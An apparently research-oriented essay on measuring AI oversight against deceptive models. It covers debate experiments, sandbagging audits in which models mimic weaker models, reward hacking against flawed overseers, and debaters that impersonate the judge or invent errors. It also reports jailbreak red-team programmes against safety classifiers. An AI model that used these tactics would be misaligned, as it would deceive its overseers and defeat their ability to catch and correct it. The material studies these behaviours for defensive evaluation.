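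Researchers should at least count the concessions. Suppose the dishonest debater concedes in 30 of 100 debates, the judge gets all of those right, and the judge is wrong in 14 of the other 70. The overall error rate is 14%. Dropping the conceded debates raises it to 20%, but that figure may be misleading too, because debaters probably concede most often when a lie is hardest to defend. If the debater had kept arguing in all 30, the overall error rate could have been anywhere from 14% to 44%. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting either single figure.

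Carro and colleagues made debaters keep to one line of reasoning in their October 2026 experiments, which involved 507 people, to prevent subtler evasions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, and tied each statement to a broader position. One false statement was that in the 1970s the United States supported research into supersonic airliners but later dropped it as unviable. A debater reluctant to lie could defend this by describing real research programmes, without denying that supersonic airliners flew. The rule prevented this by making the debater argue in line with the broader false position, that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly at or above the speed of sound.

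The rule ensures that the two sides really disagree, but it may also weaken the liar. A half-truth about research funding is harder to refute than a denial that supersonic aircraft exist. The OpenAI team that studied physics debates found that dishonest debaters did well by exploiting ambiguity, and this rule forbids a version of that tactic. An experiment could include one condition with the rule and one in which the debater may mislead in any way.

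The team inferred the strength of its debater, Claude Opus 4.5, from general benchmarks, on which it outperformed the judges, and cited evidence that larger Claude models are more persuasive. They measured the judges' knowledge before each debate but didn't report how often the debater could identify the true statement because, they argue, defending a falsehood takes other abilities, such as arguing persuasively against one's own knowledge. That is a good reason to measure those abilities as well, but without the debater's own answers, readers can't tell whether it could identify the statement it defended as false.

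One of their results with model judges does suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 was willing to deceive. They instructed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to start from the true broad position on each topic. It chose the right statement 92% of the time before a consultancy and 75% afterwards. The consultant defended the false statement in half of the sessions, so lying consultants must have cut accuracy to about 58% if honest ones left it at 92%, or to 50% if honest ones raised it to 100%. Either way, the lies changed many verdicts that had been right. This resembles the easy-lies check, except that the judge is a model and no opponent replies.

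### Models trained to hide an ability

A model could also underperform strategically, for instance to influence an evaluation's result. Researchers call this sandbagging, and a model that does it most resembles the patient who gains by failing. To study sandbagging, researchers build the equivalent of a simulator. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) used password-locking, which trains a model to do badly unless its input contains a password. The password lets researchers verify that the model still has the ability. They found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password, but that training could be unreliable when good demonstrations were not available.

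*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The percentages in the table are the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

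| Model | What the red team had done | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it underperform on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No sandbagging; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No sandbagging; switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No sandbagging; a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

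In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak and wrongly recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. By the end, it was right about Cedar and Maple but had changed its mind about Oak.

Cedar escaped detection because the red team had trained it to copy a much smaller model rather than just make mistakes. One question asked how many musical instruments someone owned, given a list that included five trombones. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8. The smaller model also gave a wrong answer that ignored the number of trombones. Mistakes like these don't look deliberate, and a below-chance test wouldn't catch Cedar either, because a weak model's scores rarely fall far below guessing.

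Looking inside the models worked better, but the blue team didn't trust the results enough to rely on them. The team used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks. They also raised false alarms on harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the red team had added to cause such errors.

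The most effective method was training, and a single correct demonstration from the task in question was enough to restore full performance in both sandbaggers. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but later analysis indicated that it would probably have exposed Oak. Training a model on demonstrations from tasks where it wasn't holding back did not restore its performance on tasks where it was, and neither did training it not to refuse requests. If debaters behave similarly, training a model not to concede openly might not stop it from underperforming in less obvious ways.

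Even the right training didn't always identify the sandbaggers, because it sometimes improved models that had been doing their best. An improvement may mean that a model was hiding an ability or that it learned something new. Oversight researchers can often ignore this difficulty, because they only need to know that the debater they finally test isn't holding back, whether or not it did so earlier.

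Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. Password-locked models are imperfect stand-ins for those models, just as volunteers pretending to have brain damage are imperfect stand-ins for real malingerers. The contest also involved only one blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

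The method is harder to apply to debate. The tasks in the contest had clear right answers, so anyone with the answer could supply a correct demonstration. Demonstrations for a dishonest debater must be lies that work on the judge in question, and experimenters may not have any. They can use a lie that succeeded in an earlier session, but a model trained to imitate it may learn only to lie that well. If the model could already lie better than any person or model that might teach it, no available demonstration would match its full ability.

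## Training a model to mislead the overseer

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at deceiving a judge without demonstrations. The model writes an argument, the judge gives a verdict, and training makes the model more likely to write arguments like those that persuaded the judge. Over thousands of attempts, this process can find tricks that work on this particular judge, including ones no researcher has thought of. A prompt that only tells the model to deceive gives it no feedback on which arguments work.

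Training can also achieve more than picking the best of several candidate arguments, which doesn't change how often the model writes each one. Many training methods reward the judge's approval but penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. If the untrained model writes argument *y* with probability *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*), and the argument earns reward *r*(*y*), the best trade-off gives it a new probability proportional to

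*π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × e<sup>*r*(*y*)/*β*</sup>,

where *β* sets the size of the penalty. Take a lie that the untrained model writes once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose it always works and earns a reward of 1, while every other argument fails and earns 0. With *β* = 0.1, the factor for the lie is about 22,000, and the fully trained model tells it 69% of the time.

But training can reward the lie, and so make it more common, only after the model has written it by chance. In 10,000 attempts, the model has a 63% chance of writing it at least once.

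### Sandwiching without a deceiver

Many oversight experiments involve no such pressure. In the sandwiching experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people answered four-choice questions with help from an Anthropic chat assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and the others were about long stories and had a five-minute limit. The assistant often made mistakes, but its developers had trained it to be helpful, and nobody told it to mislead.

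| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone, which could mean that they had learned to catch its mistakes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suggests a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. Those who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and accuracy was highest when people hadn't consulted the assistant at all. Harder questions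 probably also led to longer conversations, so this pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

A rough calculation shows that deference could be enough. If people know the answers to a share *k* of the exam questions and guess on the rest, an unassisted score of 57.2% implies that *k* is about 0.43. Now suppose they accept the assistant's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right on 57.2% of those questions, as it is overall with a simple prompt. They would score

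0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

almost exactly the observed 75.4%. The assistant is probably less accurate on questions that people find hard, so the close match may be partly luck. But the same people would score only 43% with an assistant that gave a wrong answer whenever they didn't know the right one. A good sandwiching score is therefore compatible with having no defence against deception.

Deference doesn't explain the results for the stories as easily, because few people could have known the answers without time to read. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on the stories.

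They also ran two experiments of their own with two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. An extended version of the paper, also called *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives details of the first experiment. The 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 and were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, but it seemed to help when the model was wrong.

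In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them received research suggestions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, and neither group beat the model. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

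A weak liar can't explain these null results, because nobody was lying. The model's honest mistakes were enough to mislead people, so a deceiver might not need much skill to do the same. The people who resisted GPT-3.5's mistakes may also have relied on a weakness that training would remove. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model gave the wrong one when asked directly. In 40 of them, the person got the model to contradict itself, worked out the truth by combining several replies, or both. Training a model against such judges would reward it for giving consistent answers.

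### Rewarding a model for fooling a flawed overseer

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately added this pressure. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting mistakes in how the overseer assigns it, without doing the task well. The researchers trained a model to score well with a flawed overseer and poorly with a better one, called the reference overseer.

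Let *R*<sub>O</sub> be the flawed overseer's reward and *R*<sub>ref</sub> the reference overseer's. The simplest way to combine them is

*R* = *αR*<sub>O</sub> − (1 − *α*)*R*<sub>ref</sub>.

When *α* = 1, this is ordinary training. When *α* = 0.5, work that both overseers rate equally earns nothing, however good it is, so the model has no reason to learn the task. The researchers found that training suffered, even with a flawless overseer, if the reward changed when the two overseers agreed. They therefore chose a reward that stays the same in that case. One formula with this property is

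*R* = *R*<sub>O</sub> + *λ*(*R*<sub>O</sub> − *R*<sub>ref</sub>),

where *λ* is the strength of the incentive to deceive. Suppose both overseers give an honest answer 3 points, while a deceptive answer gets 2.8 from the flawed overseer and 1 from the reference overseer. Ordinary training favours the honest answer. With *λ* = 0.75, the deceptive one earns 2.8 + 0.75 × 1.8 = 4.15 and wins easily.

The task was based on the party game Codenames. The model saw six good words and four bad ones and had to give a one-word clue. A simple program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it guessed a bad word. The true score was the number of good words it guessed before the bad one.

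The overseers were also short programs, so the researchers could give them specific flaws. A negligent overseer, for example, ignored two of the four bad words, so it overrated risky clues. The researchers tested it with three protocols. In the first, the overseer scored the clue by itself. In the second, the model named the words its clue was aimed at. In the third, a second model could also object that a bad word would come up first. When the overseer had no flaw and scored clues by itself, training produced an average true score of 3.29.

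| How the negligent overseer judged the clue | True score, ordinary training | True score, rewarded for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| The model named its target words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| A second model could also object | 2.95 | 2.87 |

When the negligent overseer worked alone, the incentive to deceive cut the true score by more than a third, but the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. Ordinary training had left much of this weakness unexploited, so an experiment without the incentive would have made the overseer look considerably safer than it was.

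Objections from a second model protected the overseer almost completely, partly because of how the experiment was designed. The second model pointed out the bad words that the overseer would have ignored, and the researchers did not reward it for deception. When the overseer instead underestimated how likely certain bad words were to come up, objections could not correct the error, and the incentive lowered the true score from 2.60 to 2.40.

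Even in a word game, the trained model was also far from a best response and did less damage than was possible. The researchers compared it with a simple search that drew eight clues at random and chose the targets that would earn the highest reward. When the model had to name its targets to the negligent overseer, training for deception lowered the true score only to 2.35, while the search lowered it to 1.09.

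### Testing oversight on models built to defeat it

A perfect reference overseer for Codenames takes a few lines of code, but nobody has one for the work that developers most want to oversee. Developers can still test oversight in conditions closer to that work, rather than test it on easier tasks and hope that the results carry over. They choose a failure that they can check, train a copy of the model to commit it while still earning good ratings, and see whether the overseer notices. If the copy can't do this undetected, that is evidence that the oversight is adequate for that model in that job, but a new model or job needs a new test.

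A developer may worry that a model writing code for a data centre will hide a security flaw. Testers could train a copy of the model to write code that looks good to the overseer but deletes a particular file on a server the model has no permission to use. Anyone can check whether the file is gone. In other fields, experts can grade the results, as in sandwiching.

When nobody knows the right answers, testers can train two copies of the model to earn high ratings while contradicting each other. If both succeed, the overseer has rated at least one wrong answer highly. If they fail, the overseer may still be rewarding the same wrong answer every time.

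Unlike ordinary sandwiching, training a model to mislead the overseer tests oversight without relying on the model already being helpful. Otherwise, a model may do honest work under a poor overseer simply because its earlier training made it helpful, and the result doesn't show how well the overseer would handle a model that had learned to exploit it.

The substitute failure has to be about as difficult as the real one. Deleting the file is a good substitute if the hard part of both failures is getting into the server unnoticed. The testers also have to think of the strategies a deceiver might use, although thinking of a strategy is usually easier than carrying it out. If the overseer relies on AI assistants, the testers need to train the assistants along with the model, in case the assistants and the model can help each other hide the failure.

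The most serious objection is that training may fail to find a deception the model could carry out. An extreme example is a secret phrase that would tell other copies of the model to start a rebellion. Training can't reward the model for saying the phrase if it never does. A model might also engage in a form of exploration hacking by avoiding successful deceptions during the test so that nobody closes the loopholes they rely on.

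Defenders of the method can reply that training can improve most deceptions step by step, because even a half-convincing lie earns some reward. Testers can also check whether training brings out the model's abilities on related tasks where they know how well it should do. This reply is weakest for a lie that works only when every part is in place, because early versions would earn nothing. Obfuscated arguments may be of this kind.

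### Training debaters against a fixed judge

The debate protocol rewards the debater defending the wrong answer for misleading the judge, so even a normally helpful model may learn to do it well.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early success in 2024. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The debater's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of the same training run rose from 31% to 67%, while the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

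Debaters trained with the logarithm of the judge's confidence as their reward won only 41% of their debates against debaters trained with the confidence itself as the reward. This is consistent with logarithmic scoring discouraging bold arguments, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The models trained to mislead the judge rarely faced an effective rebuttal. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases when it read speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work. The rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that judges reject a good lie when an opponent can rebut it.

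Kenton and colleagues published a larger experiment in August 2026. They trained one model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play two roles. As the generator, it wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. As the critic, it tried to convince a judge that a solution was wrong. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. It voted eight times on each solution. If a share *r* of the votes accepted the solution, the generator earned *r* and the critic earned 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

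They compared this with training a generator on the same judge's feedback without a critic, and with rewarding a generator directly for correct answers. The second comparison gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's feedback could achieve.

| Source of the generator's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

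Debate scored 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and the 77.3% ceiling. The gain was only about two percentage points, and the 45% is uncertain because the ceiling came from a single training run.

The results after the peak are more informative about deception. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, although nobody had asked it to. It declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone, and inserted passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating them about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge approved more solutions even though fewer were correct.

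With a critic, the generator did not develop the same tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The generator trained without a critic serves as a positive control, because the same model learned to deceive the same judge effectively when it had no opponent. It is therefore hard to argue that debate looked good only because the model could not deceive.

The control isn't perfect, because the generator may also have learned more slowly when trained with a critic. To keep that training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, that was four times smaller. Only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Comparing the two generators after equal amounts of training would help to separate this from the critic's effect.

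### The critic as deceiver

The critic becomes the dishonest side whenever the solution is right, since it still gets a higher reward for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. Its default prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It had learned to point out skipped steps, some of them real gaps, and to object to wording that left unclear, for example, whether a number had to be real. It behaved the same way under a second prompt, which contained an instruction to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Rewarding the model for winning largely removed the untrained debaters' habit of conceding, even though the default prompt still included the instruction to be honest.

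To stop the critic from winning just by writing more, the researchers tried limiting it to 50, 100 and 150 words. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive, used bold type for emphasis and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, models trained with debate will exploit the judge by default.

A word limit protects the judge by weakening the deceiver. That is legitimate if the limit is part of the protocol and will stay in place, but the result then applies only to short critiques. The limit also restricts honest critics, who may need more words to explain a subtle mistake.

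The same training produced a critic that deceived more boldly when the judge was weaker. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, which easily swayed the judge. When the generator could reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge had been with a single critique. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge because there was less deception to correct.

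### Why a steady win rate hides learning

Researchers who train a deceiver need to know whether it is still improving. In self-play, they can't judge this from the win rate, because both sides are learning at once. If the generator gets better at defending its solutions as fast as the critic gets better at attacking them, each keeps winning the same share of debates, as it would if neither had learned anything.

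Cross-play separates these cases by matching players from different stages of training. The table below gives the generator's win rate in an invented example where both players gain 100 rating points from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next.

| | Early generator | Middle generator | Late generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early critic | **50%** | 64% | 76% |
| Middle critic | 36% | **50%** | 64% |
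| Late critic | 24% | 36% | **50%** |

The bold figures are the self-play results, which never change. The generator improves along each row while the critic stays fixed, and the critic improves down each column while the generator stays fixed.

Kenton and colleagues matched each checkpoint against opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in the training run. The generator improved until about 40% of the way through training, when its accuracy also levelled off. The critic improved for roughly the first 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points.

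Comparing only nearby checkpoints can make players seem to improve when they are going round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each new generator might beat the current critic with a trick that an older critic could answer, so every short comparison would show progress even though no player was getting better overall. The researchers saw no clear sign of this. Matches between the final players and much older ones would be a stronger check, because they would also reveal lies that the final critic no longer told but that the final generator and judge could no longer resist.

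### Prompted deceivers that stop deceiving

Researchers often create a dishonest side by instructing a model to mislead. To test what happens to such a model in training, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong final answers. At first it complied, but it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer."

Later in training, the model ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Its accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model could win the judge's approval more easily by giving a correct solution than by defending a wrong one.

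With the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. At first it made vague complaints and often missed obvious errors. After training, it still invented arithmetic mistakes, and the judge still believed it. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so inventing errors still raised its reward whether or not it was following the instruction.

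Whether a model prompted to deceive keeps doing so depends on what training rewards. If researchers start with a generator that lies and reward it for approval, it may stop lying during training. A judge that is rarely wrong at the end may therefore have caught the lies, or there may have been few left to catch. To tell which, researchers need to check how often the generator still defended wrong answers. To keep it deceptive, they can assign it a wrong answer in every debate or reward it for displeasing a reference overseer, as in the Codenames experiment.

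### Training runs that went wrong

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent 2026 project with less encouraging results. It also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse over time. The project used easier problems, most of which its starting model could already solve. It limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement.

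The two projects differed in their models, problems and training methods, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. But it does show that the generator's accuracy can rise while the critic is deceiving successfully. Researchers should therefore measure how often the judge rejects correct solutions as well as how often it accepts wrong ones.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in another version of debate, in which competing provers argue and an estimator evaluates their claims. The tasks required reasoning about long texts and had checkable answers. Although Guan and Hou designed the rewards to match the theory, training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information.

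A model that exploits the estimator has found a deception that works. When the exchanges carry no information, the players may have failed to learn, so we learn little about what a capable liar could do. Guan and Hou attribute the failures to a mismatch between incentives and optimization. Honest play may be the best strategy in theory, but training improves a model through small changes and may never reach it, and the best dishonest strategy can be just as hard to reach.

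### A plateau is not a best response

A deceiver may stop improving because it has found the best lie available, because it is stuck with a mediocre lie that every small change makes worse, or because it has never written the lie that would work. Cross-play can show that learning has stopped, but it can't show which of these is the reason.

Kenton and colleagues found signs that their critic had more ability than it used. Its reward in the main experiment levelled off early, so they trained a critic separately on solutions from a frozen generator. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, which meant it could recognise many mistakes. But it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. A model trained to deceive the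 same judge could stop improving for the same reasons, well below the limit of its ability.

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows why this matters. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in this instance an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument rests on four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at debate.
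- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

The first claim requires a stable win rate and enough exploration during training that the agent isn't missing a much better strategy, whether by accident or because it is holding back. If a better dishonest strategy exists, an agent that looks honest at the end of training might adopt it later.

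Buhl and colleagues' suggestion of freezing one debater and training its opponent further gives a direct test. Let *E*(*d*) again be the judge's error rate against strategy *d*. If *d*<sub>1</sub> is the liar at the plateau and *d*<sub>2</sub> is a liar trained afresh against the frozen honest side and judge, the difference

*E*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) − *E*(*d*<sub>1</sub>)

is a lower bound on how far the first liar fell short. A clearly positive difference proves that *d*<sub>1</sub> was not a best response. A difference of zero proves much less, because both training runs may have missed the same lie. In Go, a newly trained attacker defeated a program that had withstood every earlier one.

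Repeating the test strengthens the evidence slowly. If ten independent training runs all fail to find a better lie, the success rate of such runs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Runs that start from the same model also aren't fully independent, because arguments that the model almost never writes will be rare in all of them. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting some runs from lies written by people or other models, so that training can improve on ideas the model would not have come up with.

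## Red-team studies: hours, prizes and time to success

Training can fail to produce a deception that a person would think of, and developers often pay red teams to look for such deceptions. Most published red-team studies test safeguards against misuse, such as a classifier that reads a user's conversation with a chatbot and blocks dangerous answers. The classifier has the judge's role, and the red team is the dishonest side. A jailbreak is a strategy that gets past such safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject.

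A red team can usually make many attempts on the same target, while most debaters get one attempt per story. A red team that fails is therefore more likely to have searched thoroughly, but readers can judge this only if the study reports who searched, for how long and with what help.

### What red teams report

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month prize programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Participants had to find a single approach that would make a guarded chatbot answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

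**Participants.** The team invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. They ranged from newcomers to university professors and professional red-teamers. Only about 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The active count is the relevant one, because people who never try provide no evidence.

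The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on red-teaming, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It calibrated the estimate against participants' own reports, which may overstate their hours.

**Prizes.** Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

Participants knew the system's general design, and some used other language models. In other studies, access ranges from an ordinary user's account to the model's code and parameters.

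For most of the programme, participants could submit an attempt, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. A real attacker without scientific training would find it much harder to tell whether an answer was good.

An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five questions.

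Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog to making a universal jailbreak the goal, because an approach that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The choice of questions also affects the result. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a programme with ten easy questions might have found a universal jailbreak.

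The attack in one report seemed to succeed on every question, but it exploited an error in the surrounding software. The team didn't count it, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers. But a real attacker would have benefited from the error, so a claim about the whole system has to include such cases.

### Why time to success says more than a count

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a classifier to stop a story-writing model from injuring its characters. Contractors looked for passages that described an injury but were accepted by the classifier as safe. The researchers trained new versions of the classifier on these failures and then measured how long contractors needed to find another. Some contractors worked unaided, while others had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

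| Average time to find a failure | Original classifier | After training on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (95% interval 16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Training the classifier on earlier failures roughly doubled the time red-teamers needed to find a new one. Failure counts on ordinary text showed no such change. Of 100,033 new passages, 2,447 described an injury, and each of the four versions of the classifier missed two or three of them. With so few misses, the team would have needed to test each version on roughly 58,000 passages describing an injury, about 24 times as many as it had, to show reliably that one version missed half as many as another.

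The count measures how often the classifier fails by accident, which training on deliberate attacks may not have changed. Someone who wants to deceive the classifier will look for the rare passages it gets wrong, and the time measures how hard those are to find.

The number of successes also depends on how long the red team works, since a team that works twice as long will usually find more. For the main comparison, Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time contractors spent attacking a classifier, including time spent on unsuccessful attempts, by the number of classifier failures they found. The researchers randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier for a day at a time without saying which one. This gave contractors time to learn a classifier's weaknesses, while keeping the strongest contractors from all attacking the same version.

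The times still depend on the attackers. With the tool, contractors beat the trained classifier in 26 minutes, only slightly longer than they had needed to beat the original without it, so the tool cancelled most of the gain from training. The ratio was steadier, since training roughly doubled the time with or without the tool. Comparing two safeguards against the same red team is therefore safer than treating either time as a fixed property of a safeguard.

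Successes can also differ in seriousness. Contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the better-trained classifiers, so the doubling in time to success may understate the improvement. But the researchers found more blatant failures with the same tool, partly because they searched differently, so a stronger red team would have made the classifier look worse.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute gives a much larger change. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. The first took them 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. But they used an already public weakness for the first system, and the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. The institute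 has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the time needed is more informative than whether its experts succeeded.

### A null result followed by a break

Anthropic followed its prize programme with a public challenge in February 2025. Its research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports the results.

| | Prize programme | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
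| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after learning which answers passed | Automatic grading |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

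Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered a second entrant's approach borderline and the other two approaches not universal.

It would be easy to conclude that the first safeguard was stronger, or that the first red team was weaker. The numbers support neither conclusion. If successes come at a constant rate, averaging one every *m* hours, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>. Taking the challenge's one success in 3,700 hours as a rough guide, the chance that the prize programme would find nothing is

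e<sup>−4,720/3,700</sup> ≈ 0.28.

Even if the earlier programme had tested the same system under the same conditions as the challenge, it would therefore have had more than a one-in-four chance of missing the kind of weakness that the challenge exposed.

The prize programme tested a prototype that was set to be very cautious and refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic. A safeguard that blocks this much is hard to get past, but few people would want to use the chatbot. The announcement doesn't give a refusal rate for the system in the public challenge, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two results comes from a more permissive setting.

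The challenge also made the attackers' work easier in some ways. Automatic grading let them learn quickly from each attempt, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. In normal use, it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But a determined attacker could also work for longer than a week.

If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported another null result with hundreds of participants and, assuming they worked at a steady pace, about 2,600 hours of effort. Participants can therefore work for thousands of hours without success and still find a universal jailbreak a day later. The prize may have encouraged people to continue, but their progress through the levels may have too, and there was no comparison group without a prize.

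### Total hours and hours per person

A study can have a large total of hours even if each person spent little time. In the prize programme, 183 people spent 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each. In the public challenge, the average was about 11 hours. If a weakness takes one skilled person 100 uninterrupted hours to find, a programme in which nobody works for more than 50 hours may never find it, however many people take part.

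Later tests show that this concern is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports red-team results for four of Anthropic's systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers counted an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. This criterion partly addresses Willison's objection, because an approach no longer has to be universal to count.

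| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row covers a version of the original design that refused less than 0.1% of real traffic. The four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks for it reported an average of 27 hours' work, close to the average time per person in the original programme. The only universal jailbreak for the second system took 100 hours. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, so it matters which version and tests a count covers.

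Dividing by the number of attempts adjusts for differences in effort, but the rates are still uncertain because there were so few successes. The rate for the everyday version is less than a third of the first system's. But if the two were equally vulnerable and each attempt had the same chance of success, with 14 vulnerabilities spread at random over the 893,000 attempts, the last campaign would find one or none about 15% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these counts alone don't establish it.

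For the last two systems, the team also raised the top prize, replaced four of the questions, and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. Successful attackers averaged 33 hours on the two-stage version, less than on the system before it. The drop may mean the safeguard was weaker, or that the red team was better paid and better prepared.

"Time to success" is also ambiguous because it can be measured for the whole group or for the person who succeeded. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the everyday version and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it reported 30 hours. The group figure is more useful for comparing safeguards because it includes the time of everyone who failed. A developer worried about one talented attacker should pay more attention to the 30 hours, although that figure describes only someone who succeeded.

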